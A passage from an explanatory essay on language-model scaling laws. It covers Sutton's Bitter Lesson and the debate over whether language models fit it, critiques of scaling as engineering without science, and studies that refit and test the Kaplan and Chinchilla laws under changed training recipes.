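But language models also need text, which doesn't get cheaper as computation does. If the supply of text had run out at the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla, the data penalty in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula would stay fixed, and no model, however large, could get below a loss of 1.853. That is only about 0.08 less than the formula predicts for Chinchilla itself. Rogers asks why, if computation is the answer, scaling requires more data as well. The question hardly arises in chess and Go, where a program can use computation to generate data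 by playing itself.

Rogers distinguishes a "soft" reading of the lesson, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need. Sutton's essay supports only the soft reading. Whether language models fit even that reading depends on whether the text they learn from counts as human knowledge.

### Whether language models are an instance of it

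Sutton thinks the text that language models learn from counts as human knowledge. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that the models use massive computation but added that they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Adding more of that knowledge improves the models and feels good, which Sutton recognises as the early stage of the pattern he described in "The Bitter Lesson". He expects the models to reach the limits of the internet and lose to systems that can get more data from experience. Language models would then be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost to a more general one.

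This surprised many people, but it is consistent with the essay. A model trained to continue human text fits fairly well the description of an agent that contains what we have discovered. Those who read the essay the other way can point out that all its examples show researchers writing their own ideas into programs, which nobody does when training on a trillion words of other people's writing. Rogers calls this a loophole and thinks scaling has increased the dependence on handcrafted knowledge. Some of the handcrafting is deliberate. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars companies spend on doctors and PhDs who write questions and model answers. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists to help turn their reasoning into code.

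Sutton had already set out an alternative in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), written with David Silver, his former student and the leader of the AlphaGo project. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they argue that the industry will run out of high-quality human data, that some breakthroughs lie beyond current human knowledge, and that imitation can make a system competent but not truly creative. They therefore want agents that act, observe the results and keep learning.

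Patel asked why such an agent couldn't start as a language model. Sutton replied that in every case of the bitter lesson, people could have started with human knowledge and added the scalable method afterwards. He said that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad" because people get locked into the first approach.

Karpathy agrees that people shape language models at every stage, from the text to the reinforcement learning exercises, and that nobody has a clean algorithm that could be released into the world to learn from experience alone. But he doubts that such an algorithm exists, and he finds the two usual examples of one unconvincing. AlphaZero did learn from nothing, but in a game so simple and closed that he calls it a harder tic-tac-toe. He argues that animals start with brains that evolution has already set up, which is why a zebra can run within an hour of its birth. What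 looks like learning in animals is often the brain maturing, or a small adjustment to something powerful that was there from the start.

An artificial network has no evolutionary history, so its billions of parameters need a sensible starting point from another source. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to get that starting point from internet documents before reinforcement learning. He calls the resulting models "ghosts", statistical imitations of humanity, and thinks they may or may not become more like animals over time. He still considers the Bitter Lesson correct, as an ideal to pursue that one might never reach.

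Patel gave his own answer on the Dwarkesh Podcast about a week after the interview. He said that using fossil fuels was not a dead end for our civilisation, even though they will run out, and that human text could play the same part for AI. He expects language models to reach general human-level ability first and then build successors on Sutton's principles.

The history of Go seems to favour Patel. AlphaGo, which learned from human games, was the first program to beat a top champion, and only 19 months later the same laboratory replaced it with a program that learned without them. The newer program kept the combination of deep networks and search. Starting from human data did not prevent the team from later doing without it. But Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, which gave the newer program something else to learn from. Much of what people ask of a language model has neither,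 and Rogers argues that people will always have to supply human knowledge where that knowledge is what a model has to capture. Rogers also points out that if a chatbot learned by practising on customers, they would suffer from its mistakes.

In the conversation with Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls it "a big mistake" to address the shortage by using more computing power to generate training text with models, because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Khurram Javed, his former student and business partner, adds that engineers still have to decide which synthetic data is good. Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, objects that newer self-driving car companies train their systems mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answers that engineers keep correcting those simulators against the real world, and that he wants the agent to build and correct its own.

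### Goals, feedback and learning on the job

Besides arguing that text will run out, Sutton objects that language models have no goals, and he defines intelligence by the ability to achieve them. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal, Sutton replied that predicting tokens does not influence them. A chess program's moves can be judged by whether it wins or loses, but there is no comparable test for a model that learns to say what a person would say. Sutton concludes that such a model can't even have prior knowledge, since there is no truth for that knowledge to be about.

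Patel answered on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation is reinforcement learning with an episode one token long. He is partly right, since the model makes a guess and the loss penalises a bad one. But the pretraining text is fixed, so the next word is the same whatever the model guesses, and the model can't learn the consequences of its own actions, as Sutton thinks an agent should.

The reply is much weaker once a company trains a language model further with rewards for solving problems. Patel raised this in the interview, citing models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a program looking for a proof has a goal, but said mathematics is different because one can compute the consequences of a step, whereas an agent must learn how the physical world behaves.

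By the following summer he had extended the exception. *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, an article in The Decoder, describes a speech in which he says discovery requires generating variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He says ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation step, so a good new idea "flickers away and is lost". But he counts the proof-finding system AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code among the systems capable of true discovery, because a proof checker or a program's tests can be used to separate good attempts from bad ones. Claude Code is a language model with tools attached. If it qualifies, then language models can take part in discovery, and the remaining disagreement is about how many important tasks come with a reliable check.

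Sutton's remaining objection is that the models stop learning once they are in use. The world is far bigger than any mind, so nobody can teach an agent everything in advance about the clients and colleagues it will meet. Karpathy responds that models do adapt to what is in their prompt, and that agents can keep written notes between sessions. Javed accepts that this changes what a model does but wants the parameters to change too. He knows of two partial examples, both from the coding tool Cursor, whose developers regularly update models on batches of data from many users. Batches are necessary because a network that trains on one new example at a time tends to lose what it had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

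Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the problem is "totally curable". He would give every parameter its own learned rate of change, so that most barely move, and keep adding new units with random starting values to preserve the network's capacity to learn. Javed doubts that these algorithms would work on an existing language model, and thinks a new model would have to be trained with them from the beginning.

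OaK, Sutton's design for an agent that sets its own sub-problems and learns from them, has no large-scale demonstration yet. When he presented it at MIT in May 2026, he admitted that the main reason was that the field still lacks reliable continual learning, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He also left open whether something else would overtake language models, saying "we just have to see". *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he started a company, Oak Lab, in July to pursue the idea. The company aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns in real time on 20 watts. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling today's deep learning "weak and inefficient". Javed expects results to get worse before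 they get better, which he says is why the big laboratories can't follow.

The argument for a challenger to language models is, for now, a forecast from four historical cases, while language models are supported by measured scaling curves. Sutton's lesson is some reason not to take much comfort in this difference, because in his account hand-built methods always look better in the early years. But the lesson doesn't imply that OaK in particular will win.

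In *Richard Sutton*, Sutton also calls language models "not a good way to do science", a complaint separate from which methods win. When Patel cited the models' success on hard mathematics as evidence that they generalise, Sutton answered that nobody can tell, because their makers have trained them on so much data that we have to guess what they already knew.

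## The case that this is engineering without science

Sutton's complaint about science is part of a wider critique that people who scale up language models are doing engineering and mistaking it for science. Critics can hold this view and still accept that scaling works. In "AI scaling myths", published in 2024 in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the improvement from scaling "truly striking in its predictability" but dispute most of what people infer from it.

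At its strongest, the critique runs as follows. A company can spend $100 million on a training run, reach the loss it forecast and sell a useful product. Still nobody can say why the loss fell as it did, how far the curve continues, what the next model will be able to do, or when it will make something up. This bundles together five charges, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest:

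- Building a system that works is different from understanding language, thought or the system itself.
- The curves describe how loss falls but do not explain it.
- "Law" is too strong a word for formulas fitted under particular training conditions.
- The scaling hypothesis is too loose for any result to refute it.
- Greater scale does not make models reliable.

Dario Amodei, who has staked a company on scaling, accepts two of them. When Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast why scaling works, he said that "we still don't know" and that it is almost entirely an empirical fact. In November 2024 he called "scaling laws" a misnomer for "empirical regularities", according to a news report that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes. He said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain.

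### Chomsky and Norvig on success

This argument predates scaling laws. At a 2011 MIT symposium, the linguist Noam Chomsky said that researchers who applied statistics to language had adopted a notion of success that was new to science, because they were content with "approximating unanalyzed data". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3* (2022), explains the complaint with a comparison to botany, where a person can list every flower in the world without asking why biology produced these flowers and not others. Chomsky wanted a theory of language to explain why human languages are the way they are, for example why English speakers form a question by moving a whole phrase and why no language forms one by reversing the order of the words.

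Chomsky told Marcus in a 2022 email that GPT-3 explains nothing about language because it would work just as well on "impossible languages", which no child could pick up in the normal way. He compared it to a theory of everything in physics that consists of the words "Anything goes". *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), a newspaper essay, called such models' predictions about language superficial. Soon afterwards, in an interview with Ramin Mirfakhraie, *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (2023), Chomsky added an objection he considered minor, that small children master the basics of a language from sparse evidence while the models scan astronomical amounts of text. Scaling widens that gap, since each improvement takes more text.

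Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, restate the main objection in terms of epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to track the planets around a stationary Earth. Enough epicycles can trace any path, so we can learn nothing about how planets really move from a good fit. Likewise, if a neural network can fit any pattern, we can learn nothing about English from its success with English.

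Futrell and Mahowald think this is short-sighted, and part of it can be tested by experiment. A network might be able to fit any language in principle and still learn some more easily than others. In 2024 Julie Kallini and four colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, trained small models on English and on versions of English altered in ways that no human language uses. The models did worse on the altered versions, and much worse on shuffled words, but reversing the word order made little difference. That contradicts Chomsky's blanket claim, although the reversed English suggests that a language can be easy for a model and impossible for a child. Futrell and Mahowald also cite tests of grammar, such as whether a model expects "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", where the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2 gave the correct verb form more probability in nearly all such sentences.

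Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, answered Chomsky's 2011 remarks at length in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agrees that engineering success is not the measure of science, but says it shows that "something is working right" and so is evidence for a model, though not proof. He also notes that earlier claims about the limits of statistics have held up badly. In 1957 Chomsky argued that no statistical model could tell "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse, since neither had ever occurred. Decades later Fernando Pereira trained a fairly simple model on newspaper text, and it gave the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

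Norvig's larger point is that describing things accurately is ordinary science. He went through an issue of the journal *Science* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes and judged, while admitting he may be biased, that every item had more to do with accurate modelling than with insight. He adds that a neat rule can feel like insight and be wrong. When he checked "I before E except after C" against a trillion words of English, "I before E" alone was right 79 percent of the time. Adding "except after C" lowered the figure to 75 percent, because of words such as "science" and "species".

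One of Norvig's examples supports Chomsky's side more than his own. Suppose every Supreme Court justice at a meeting shakes hands with every other. We can find the number of handshakes by reasoning that n justices make n(n − 1)/2, or by looking it up in a table that covers up to nine justices. Both methods work for a court of nine or fewer. If Congress added a tenth justice, the table would have no entry, but the reasoning would still give the answer, 45. Norvig grants that the reasoning is more useful here. Companies that rely on scaling face a similar problem when they want to know the loss of a model larger than any they have trained. A scaling law predicts that loss without supplying the reasoning they would need to judge whether to trust the prediction.

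### Alchemy and steam engines

Critics inside machine learning have made a similar complaint. In December 2017, the month Baidu published its learning curves, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi said in a prize acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy", relying on tricks that worked well but that hardly anyone understood. According to Matthew Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (2018), Rahimi charges that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another. Baidu's curves partly met the second complaint, because researchers could use them to compare designs on small datasets, but they did not help explain why some algorithms work and others fail.

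Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called Ali Rahimi's speech insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before the theory of flight, and the computer before computer science. He thought the demand for theory had already done harm. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked, because nobody could prove that training them would succeed. He compared this neglect to looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

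Rahimi conceded much of this in *Response to Yann LeCun*, and the two men disagreed less than their language suggested. Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods "speed us up", and said he was asking for simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from, since "math for math's sake won't help".

LeCun's history is mostly sound, though the computer is a poor example, since Alan Turing published his theory of computation in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer. But the steam engine also shows that engineers without a theory may not know how much improvement is possible. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, and engineers couldn't work out how much better engines could get until 1824, when Sadi Carnot argued that there is a limit to the work any engine can get from a given amount of heat, and that the limit depends only on the temperatures the engine runs between.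 For language models, the nearest equivalent to Carnot's limit is the irreducible loss, which researchers can only estimate by fitting the same scaling curve whose continuation is in doubt.

The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) instead compares alchemy with cryptography before Claude Shannon and others gave it a theory. This comparison is less favorable to LeCun's side. People trusted ciphers for generations because nobody had broken them yet, but the ciphers were eventually broken.

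Someone can reject the scaling hypothesis and still defend machines that work before anyone understands them. LeCun has defended such machines, and in 2024 AI Snake Oil listed him among the researchers who had made the sceptical case about scaling.

### Kepler, Boyle and the word "law"

Kepler's and Boyle's laws give defenders of scaling laws a better historical argument than steam engines do. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published the rule that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. He found this power law, with an exponent of 1.5, by fitting other people's observations, and Isaac Newton derived it from gravity in 1687. Robert Boyle reported in 1662 that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. Physicists only settled on the explanation, that molecules hitting the walls cause the pressure, about two centuries later. Kepler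 and Boyle were doing science, so the lack of an explanation does not by itself make scaling laws unscientific.

The trouble with this argument is that we remember the regularities that worked out. In the 1770s astronomers took up the Titius–Bode rule, a simple formula that fitted the known planets' distances from the Sun. It was right to within about 2 percent for Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, and nearly right for Ceres, discovered in 1801. For Neptune, discovered in 1846, it gave 39 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, but the actual figure is 30. There is still no accepted explanation for why the rule worked as well as it did. It passed two tests on new cases and failed the third, which is a reason for caution about any forecast that rests on a run of successes.

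It is hard to say what made Kepler's and Boyle's regularities laws, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* shows. It is probably true that no sphere of gold is a mile across, and that no sphere of uranium is either. Only the statement about uranium looks like a law, because a lump that size would set off a nuclear chain reaction, while nothing comparable rules out the gold sphere. Philosophers disagree about what the difference consists in, but they commonly expect a law to support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen in cases that have not arisen. The philosopher Marc Lange bases his account on this idea, holding roughly that laws are truths that would still hold under any supposition consistent with them. "Everyone in this room is sitting" may be true, but it fails this test because it would stop being true if someone shouted "Fire!"

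Kepler's rule does well by this standard. It holds for planets that nobody had discovered in 1619. It also holds for the moons of Jupiter, with the same exponent but a different coefficient.

Scaling laws do fairly well too, as long as the training recipe stays the same. Engineers use them to estimate what a model's loss would have been with half the compute, and OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 shows that such estimates can be right far outside the range of the data the laws were fitted to. This makes them more robust than Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Marcus, in a Fortune article (2025), says that scaling laws are observations like Moore's law, not universal laws like gravity. But Moore's law describes what an industry achieved year by year and would have ended if chipmakers had stopped investing, whereas the relation between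 compute and loss does not depend on whether anyone keeps buying compute.

Narayanan and Kapoor's examples have the same weakness. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s because manufacturers decided that further increases were expensive and mostly pointless. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s because airlines preferred to save fuel. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in AI Snake Oil that a trendline "contains no clue that it is about to plateau". That matters to investors, since companies may stop scaling without warning, but it doesn't show that the loss would stop falling if they kept scaling.

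Scaling laws predict much less well when the training recipe or the task changes. A different learning-rate schedule helped move the exponent relating the best model size to compute from 0.73 to about 0.50, and the exponents Baidu measured differed nearly fivefold between word prediction and images. The exponent in Kepler's third law, by contrast, is 1.5 for every planet and every observer.

Scaling laws are more like the law of thermal expansion, by which a heated metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature. Each metal has its own coefficient, which engineers measure and look up. The law holds only under certain conditions, and the bar will not lengthen as expected if someone is hammering on both ends. A law can have such limits. The encyclopedia counts Galileo's law of free fall as a plausible law even though it applies only on Earth. But the conditions have to be more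 specific than "other things being equal", because otherwise the law could mean only that the bar follows the formula whenever it follows the formula.

Scaling laws come close to being unfalsifiable, because teams such as Baidu's retune the runs that drift off the predicted line. If "well tuned" just means "on the line", no run can count against the law. Researchers can avoid this by settling the tuning procedure beforehand, or by writing down the forecast before the run ends, as OpenAI did.

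Even a secure law would not satisfy Chomsky's demand for an explanation. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a generalisation can't explain its own instances, because "every F is G" gives no reason why this particular F is G. By the same reasoning, saying that GPT-4 reached its loss because of the scaling law explains nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists have distinguished some regularities, such as the tides and the photoelectric effect, from laws because they thought these needed a deeper explanation. The researchers now working on a "learning mechanics" also treat scaling curves as something to explain, so the curves seem to belong in this group, and Amodei's "empirical regularities" is a more accurate name for them than "laws".

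### What would refute the scaling hypothesis

Whether any result could show that the scaling hypothesis is wrong matters more than whether the work is called science or engineering. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin trace the difficulty of testing the hypothesis to the way researchers talk about "emergent" abilities. On the definition they adopt, such an ability appears abruptly as models grow, and nobody can easily predict when. Because the definition includes unpredictability, no result counts against the hypothesis. If an ability appears, that confirms it, and if none does, the model may just need ten times the compute. Cognitive scientists also describe some human abilities as emergent, but they start with abilities people plainly have and try to explain how simple parts produce them, and those explanations can fail.

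The weak hypothesis, which concerns only loss, also takes more care to test than it first seems. In discussing how to falsify it, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin put the size of the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute is 0.05, so, taken literally, the best-known scaling law refutes the hypothesis. Barkeshli and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla data, which includes a loss floor, gives 0.18 and supports it. The stated range is probably a slip, but it shows that testing a claim about exponents requires specifying the formula, the floor and the range.

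The strong hypothesis could get some content from the theory behind it, called the compression hypothesis. Branwen argues that large models have to stop memorising and find general methods. Supporters of the compression hypothesis go further and think that the patterns a model extracts amount to a simulation of the world that produced the text. There is some evidence for this. Researchers who trained a language model on moves from the board game Othello found that it represented the board internally and relied on that representation when choosing moves. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found little work on whether the complexity of models changes during training as the hypothesis requires.

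They also doubt that anyone knows how to measure these abilities. People's scores on different parts of an IQ test rise and fall together, which is why psychologists think the tests measure something. The critics consider reports that GPT-4 has an IQ of 150 meaningless because language models' scores do not show this pattern. They add that the models may still be intelligent, since things were hot and cold before anyone invented the thermometer. They want researchers to say, before training a model, which abilities they expect it to have.

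Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument from the user's point of view. Scaling laws, they write in AI Snake Oil, describe only perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss. (Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7, equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens at each step.) Users care about new abilities, and no regularity gives us reason to expect these to keep appearing. They might stop if models can learn only tasks that appear in their training text, because more text would then stop helping once it no longer added new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor call the evidence on whether models are limited in this way incomplete, but they lean towards thinking so because models did poorly on tests of learning to solve unfamiliar problems.

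That last piece of evidence soon weakened. In December 2024, six months after the essay, OpenAI's model o3 scored 76 percent on ARC-AGI, a well-known test of that kind, where GPT-4o had scored about 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that there is "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will lead to artificial general intelligence. Their own argument does not justify that much confidence, because if nobody can predict which abilities the next increase in scale will bring, nobody can be nearly certain that it will not bring a particular one. They have other reasons for their conclusion, including the cost of new data and pressure from customers for smaller, cheaper models.

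But OpenAI had trained o3 further with reinforcement learning and let it spend far more compute on each answer, rather than simply training a larger model on more text. Supporters of scaling count this as a new scaling law, for inference compute. Marcus counts it as evidence for his side, since he had predicted that the field would need new techniques. Because nobody fixed the meaning of "scaling" in advance, supporters can protect the hypothesis from refutation by counting every increase in compute as scaling, and Marcus can protect his position by counting every new method as abandoning it.

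### Reliability

The charge about reliability is the most practical of the five, and Marcus has pressed it longest. His essay in the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), opens with a failed forecast from 2016, when Hinton told a conference that deep learning would obviously outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. Marcus went on to argue that scale improves the prediction of words, which is not the same as "genuine comprehension". He recalls in Fortune that Altman, Elon Musk and LeCun publicly ridiculed him for it. He returned to these lines in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (Marcus, 2024) and judged them still true.

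His evidence at the time came from GPT-3 and models like it. Yasaman Razeghi, Sameer Singh and colleagues had found that such models were much better at arithmetic with numbers common in their training text. Another model, with hundreds of billions of parameters, got no more than 80 percent of simple three-digit sums right, while a pocket calculator gets them all right. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had produced text citing imaginary experts on the benefits of eating socks after meditation.

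Examples like these have become outdated, and later models have won gold medals in mathematics. But the charge does not depend on those examples. Because the loss is an average, it can keep falling while a model still makes serious mistakes in unusual cases. Marcus, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* (2025), says that the main problem was always that the systems would never be reliable enough. He expected them to keep having trouble with hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), reasoning and unusual inputs, even with more data. Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi have since tried to estimate how much compute it would take to make such errors rare.

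Marcus also cites surveys in which most companies report little return on generative AI. These are weak evidence that the models are unreliable, since firms may be slow to reorganise their work or may find the tools too expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share his doubts about scaling, wrote in 2024 that capability was no longer holding back adoption and that cost was one of the real obstacles.

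The sceptics also disagree about what to do instead. Marcus sees Sutton's lecture at the field's largest conference in late 2025 as one sign that opinion has turned his way. But Marcus regards language models as nearly blank slates that have shown the limits of learning everything from data, and he wants systems that start with some grammar and with representations of space, time and causality. Sutton has the opposite complaint about language models, and the Bitter Lesson lists space among the things researchers should not build in.

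## Do the measured laws hold when the training recipe changes?

In 2020 and 2022, teams at OpenAI and DeepMind ran similar experiments and gave conflicting advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. If a scaling law holds only for the training recipe of the team that fitted it, other teams shouldn't rely on it. Researchers have since rerun the old experiments and trained thousands of new models with different text, networks and settings, so we can check how far the laws hold under other recipes.

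### Why the 2020 and 2022 advice differed

The disagreement is about how fast the best model size grows with compute. Kaplan and colleagues first got an exponent of 0.88 and lowered it to 0.73 after correcting for their training settings, while Hoffmann and colleagues got about 0.50. For the compute budget of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, an exponent of 0.73 gives a model of about 800 billion parameters, and 0.88 gives nearly 4 trillion.

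Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to look for the cause. The runs covered 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two collections of web text. They began by copying the 2020 set-up, then corrected it step by step. The last row of the table keeps the first two corrections but drops the learning-rate decay again.

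| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to the length of the run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted compute, which omitted about 10 percent of the compute in the larger models and about 90 percent in the smallest. Small models therefore appeared to use far less compute than they did. This made the estimated best model size too small at small compute budgets, and the line relating best size to budget too steep.

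Engineers raise the learning rate gradually during a warm-up at the start of training. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, that was about as much text as the best model should have seen in its whole run, so only a tiny model trained on a lot of text could get past the warm-up. At larger budgets the problem went away, and the best model size rose sharply.

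Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate decay schedule, but correcting it moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Tuning the optimiser removed the rest of the discrepancy. The 2020 team had used 524,288 tokens for each parameter update, so the best small models got only a few hundred updates.

The critics are right that the 2020 exponent depended more on the training recipe than on language. But all of these flaws shrink as models grow, because the last layer becomes a small share of the computation, a fixed warm-up becomes a small share of the run, and the choice of settings has less effect. Companies applied the rule to models so large that the reasons for its steep slope no longer held.

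The forecast of loss held up better than the advice on model size. Porian and colleagues found that the curve of loss against compute from their copy of the 2020 set-up nearly matches the one from their tuned set-up. The poor settings raised the loss of the small models, but leaving out some of the compute made those models appear to use less than they did, and the two errors nearly cancelled. Porian and colleagues think this may be a coincidence.

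### The error in the Chinchilla fit

The 2022 study also had a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, four researchers at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the study's fitted formula without the data. They used a figure that shows each training run as a coloured dot, whose position gives the model's size and compute and whose colour gives the loss. They converted the figure to a format that stores every dot's coordinates, then matched the colours to the figure's colour scale, which fixes each loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs and set aside five with unusually high losses.

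| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size coefficient and exponent | 406 and 0.34 | 482 and 0.35 |
| Data coefficient and exponent | 411 and 0.28 | 2,085 and 0.37 |
| Best split of Gopher's compute | 30 billion parameters, 2.8 trillion tokens | 67 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens |

Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the main cause was their fitting program, which averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. Rounding added to the error. The paper gives the data exponent as 0.28 instead of the team's own value of 0.2849, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also explains why the team reported such a narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent of the best model size. Justifying that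 precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

The refit removes a contradiction in the 2022 paper. The published formula gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20, and the paper's other two methods also put the optimum at about 20. The refitted formula agrees with those methods, and its optimal model for Gopher's training compute is almost exactly the size of Chinchilla. The refit also shrinks the predicted gap in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher from 0.057 to about 0.026, which makes Chinchilla look less impressive.

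The figure of 20 tokens per parameter has held up in another check. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts for all 50 models in the 2022 paper differ from the standard formula, by up to 15 percent. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts and got about 20 each time. The exponents were more sensitive to the counts. When they shifted every model's count by the same amount, up to 40 million parameters in either direction, the size exponent ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. This is a realistic concern because researchers disagree about whether to count the layers that handle the vocabulary.

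### A formula with the wrong shape

Even with corrected numbers, the law from Hoffmann and colleagues implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one, because it adds separate penalties for limited size and limited text. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predictable Scale* with about 1,000 models and roughly 3 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. They found that the benefit of more text depends on the size of the model. Their law, Farseer, lets the exponent on data vary with model size. In their fit, the exponent falls from about 0.46 for a model of 100 million parameters to about 0.21 for one of 6.4 billion.

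Farseer predicted six larger or unusual runs, including a 25.1-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 0.5 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for the Chinchilla formula. It also implies that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute. Li and colleagues point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 follow this trend, but this is weak support because companies also train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

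Farseer's size term is not a power law, and its formula has no irreducible loss. As models get ever larger, the predicted loss falls almost to zero, which cannot be right because text is partly unpredictable. So although Farseer fit this team's data best, it must fail at some scale beyond that data.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tried a smaller repair at Meta. They raise the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

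$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Any other value makes the effect of training text depend on model size, as it did in the 2020 law. On the paper's own 134 training runs, the new formula predicted the largest held-out models with an average error of 0.7 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the Chinchilla formula and 4.0 percent for Farseer. On the runs the Farseer team published, the three formulas had similar errors at the largest scale, between 2.3 and 2.5 percent.

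Farseer lost most of its advantage when Videau and colleagues fitted every formula with the same general-purpose program. Its nine adjustable numbers may need the special step-by-step procedure its designers used. Whether or not that explains the loss, a forecaster has to trust the fitting method as well as the formula. At the largest compute budgets, the Meta and Chinchilla formulas disagree by up to a factor of 100 on the best number of tokens per parameter.

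### Changing the text

Most scaling studies use one mixture of text throughout. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, 2026) trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 23 datasets made from the same web crawl. For 14 of the datasets they filtered the text, for example by removing offensive pages, filler or near-duplicates. For the other nine they had a language model rewrite it as clearer prose, questions and answers, or textbook chapters, sometimes mixed with the original.

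The choice of training text affected both the level and the steepness of the loss curves. Across five versions of the web text with successive filters, the size exponent ranged from 0.26 to 0.44 and the data exponent from 0.16 to 0.23. Datasets with larger exponents tended to have larger coefficients too, so their loss started higher but fell faster. The curves therefore cross, and the best dataset for a small model can be worse for a large one. This undermines the practice, dating back to Baidu's study, of comparing options at small scale and expecting the ranking to hold at larger scale.

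Ardalani and colleagues forecast that, at the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1, the best number of tokens per parameter differs by a factor of up to 182 between datasets. But their largest possible run, 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, would use about 10²² operations, and Llama 3.1 used nearly 4,000 times that. The fits also put the irreducible loss of the five filtered datasets between 0.05 and 0.50. An irreducible loss of 0.05 would mean that a perfect model typically gives the right next token a probability of 95 percent, which is hard to believe of web text. Fits that estimate irreducible loss this poorly are a weak basis for extrapolating so far beyond the data.

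The compute exponent varied much less. It stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 across the same five datasets, because those with a larger size exponent tended to have a smaller data exponent.

### Changing the network

Baidu's researchers found that a better network lowers the curve by the same proportion at every scale, and most of the field still expects this. Liu and Gore argue that generic features of today's models fix the size and data exponents at about one third, so new designs and new training text change only the coefficients.

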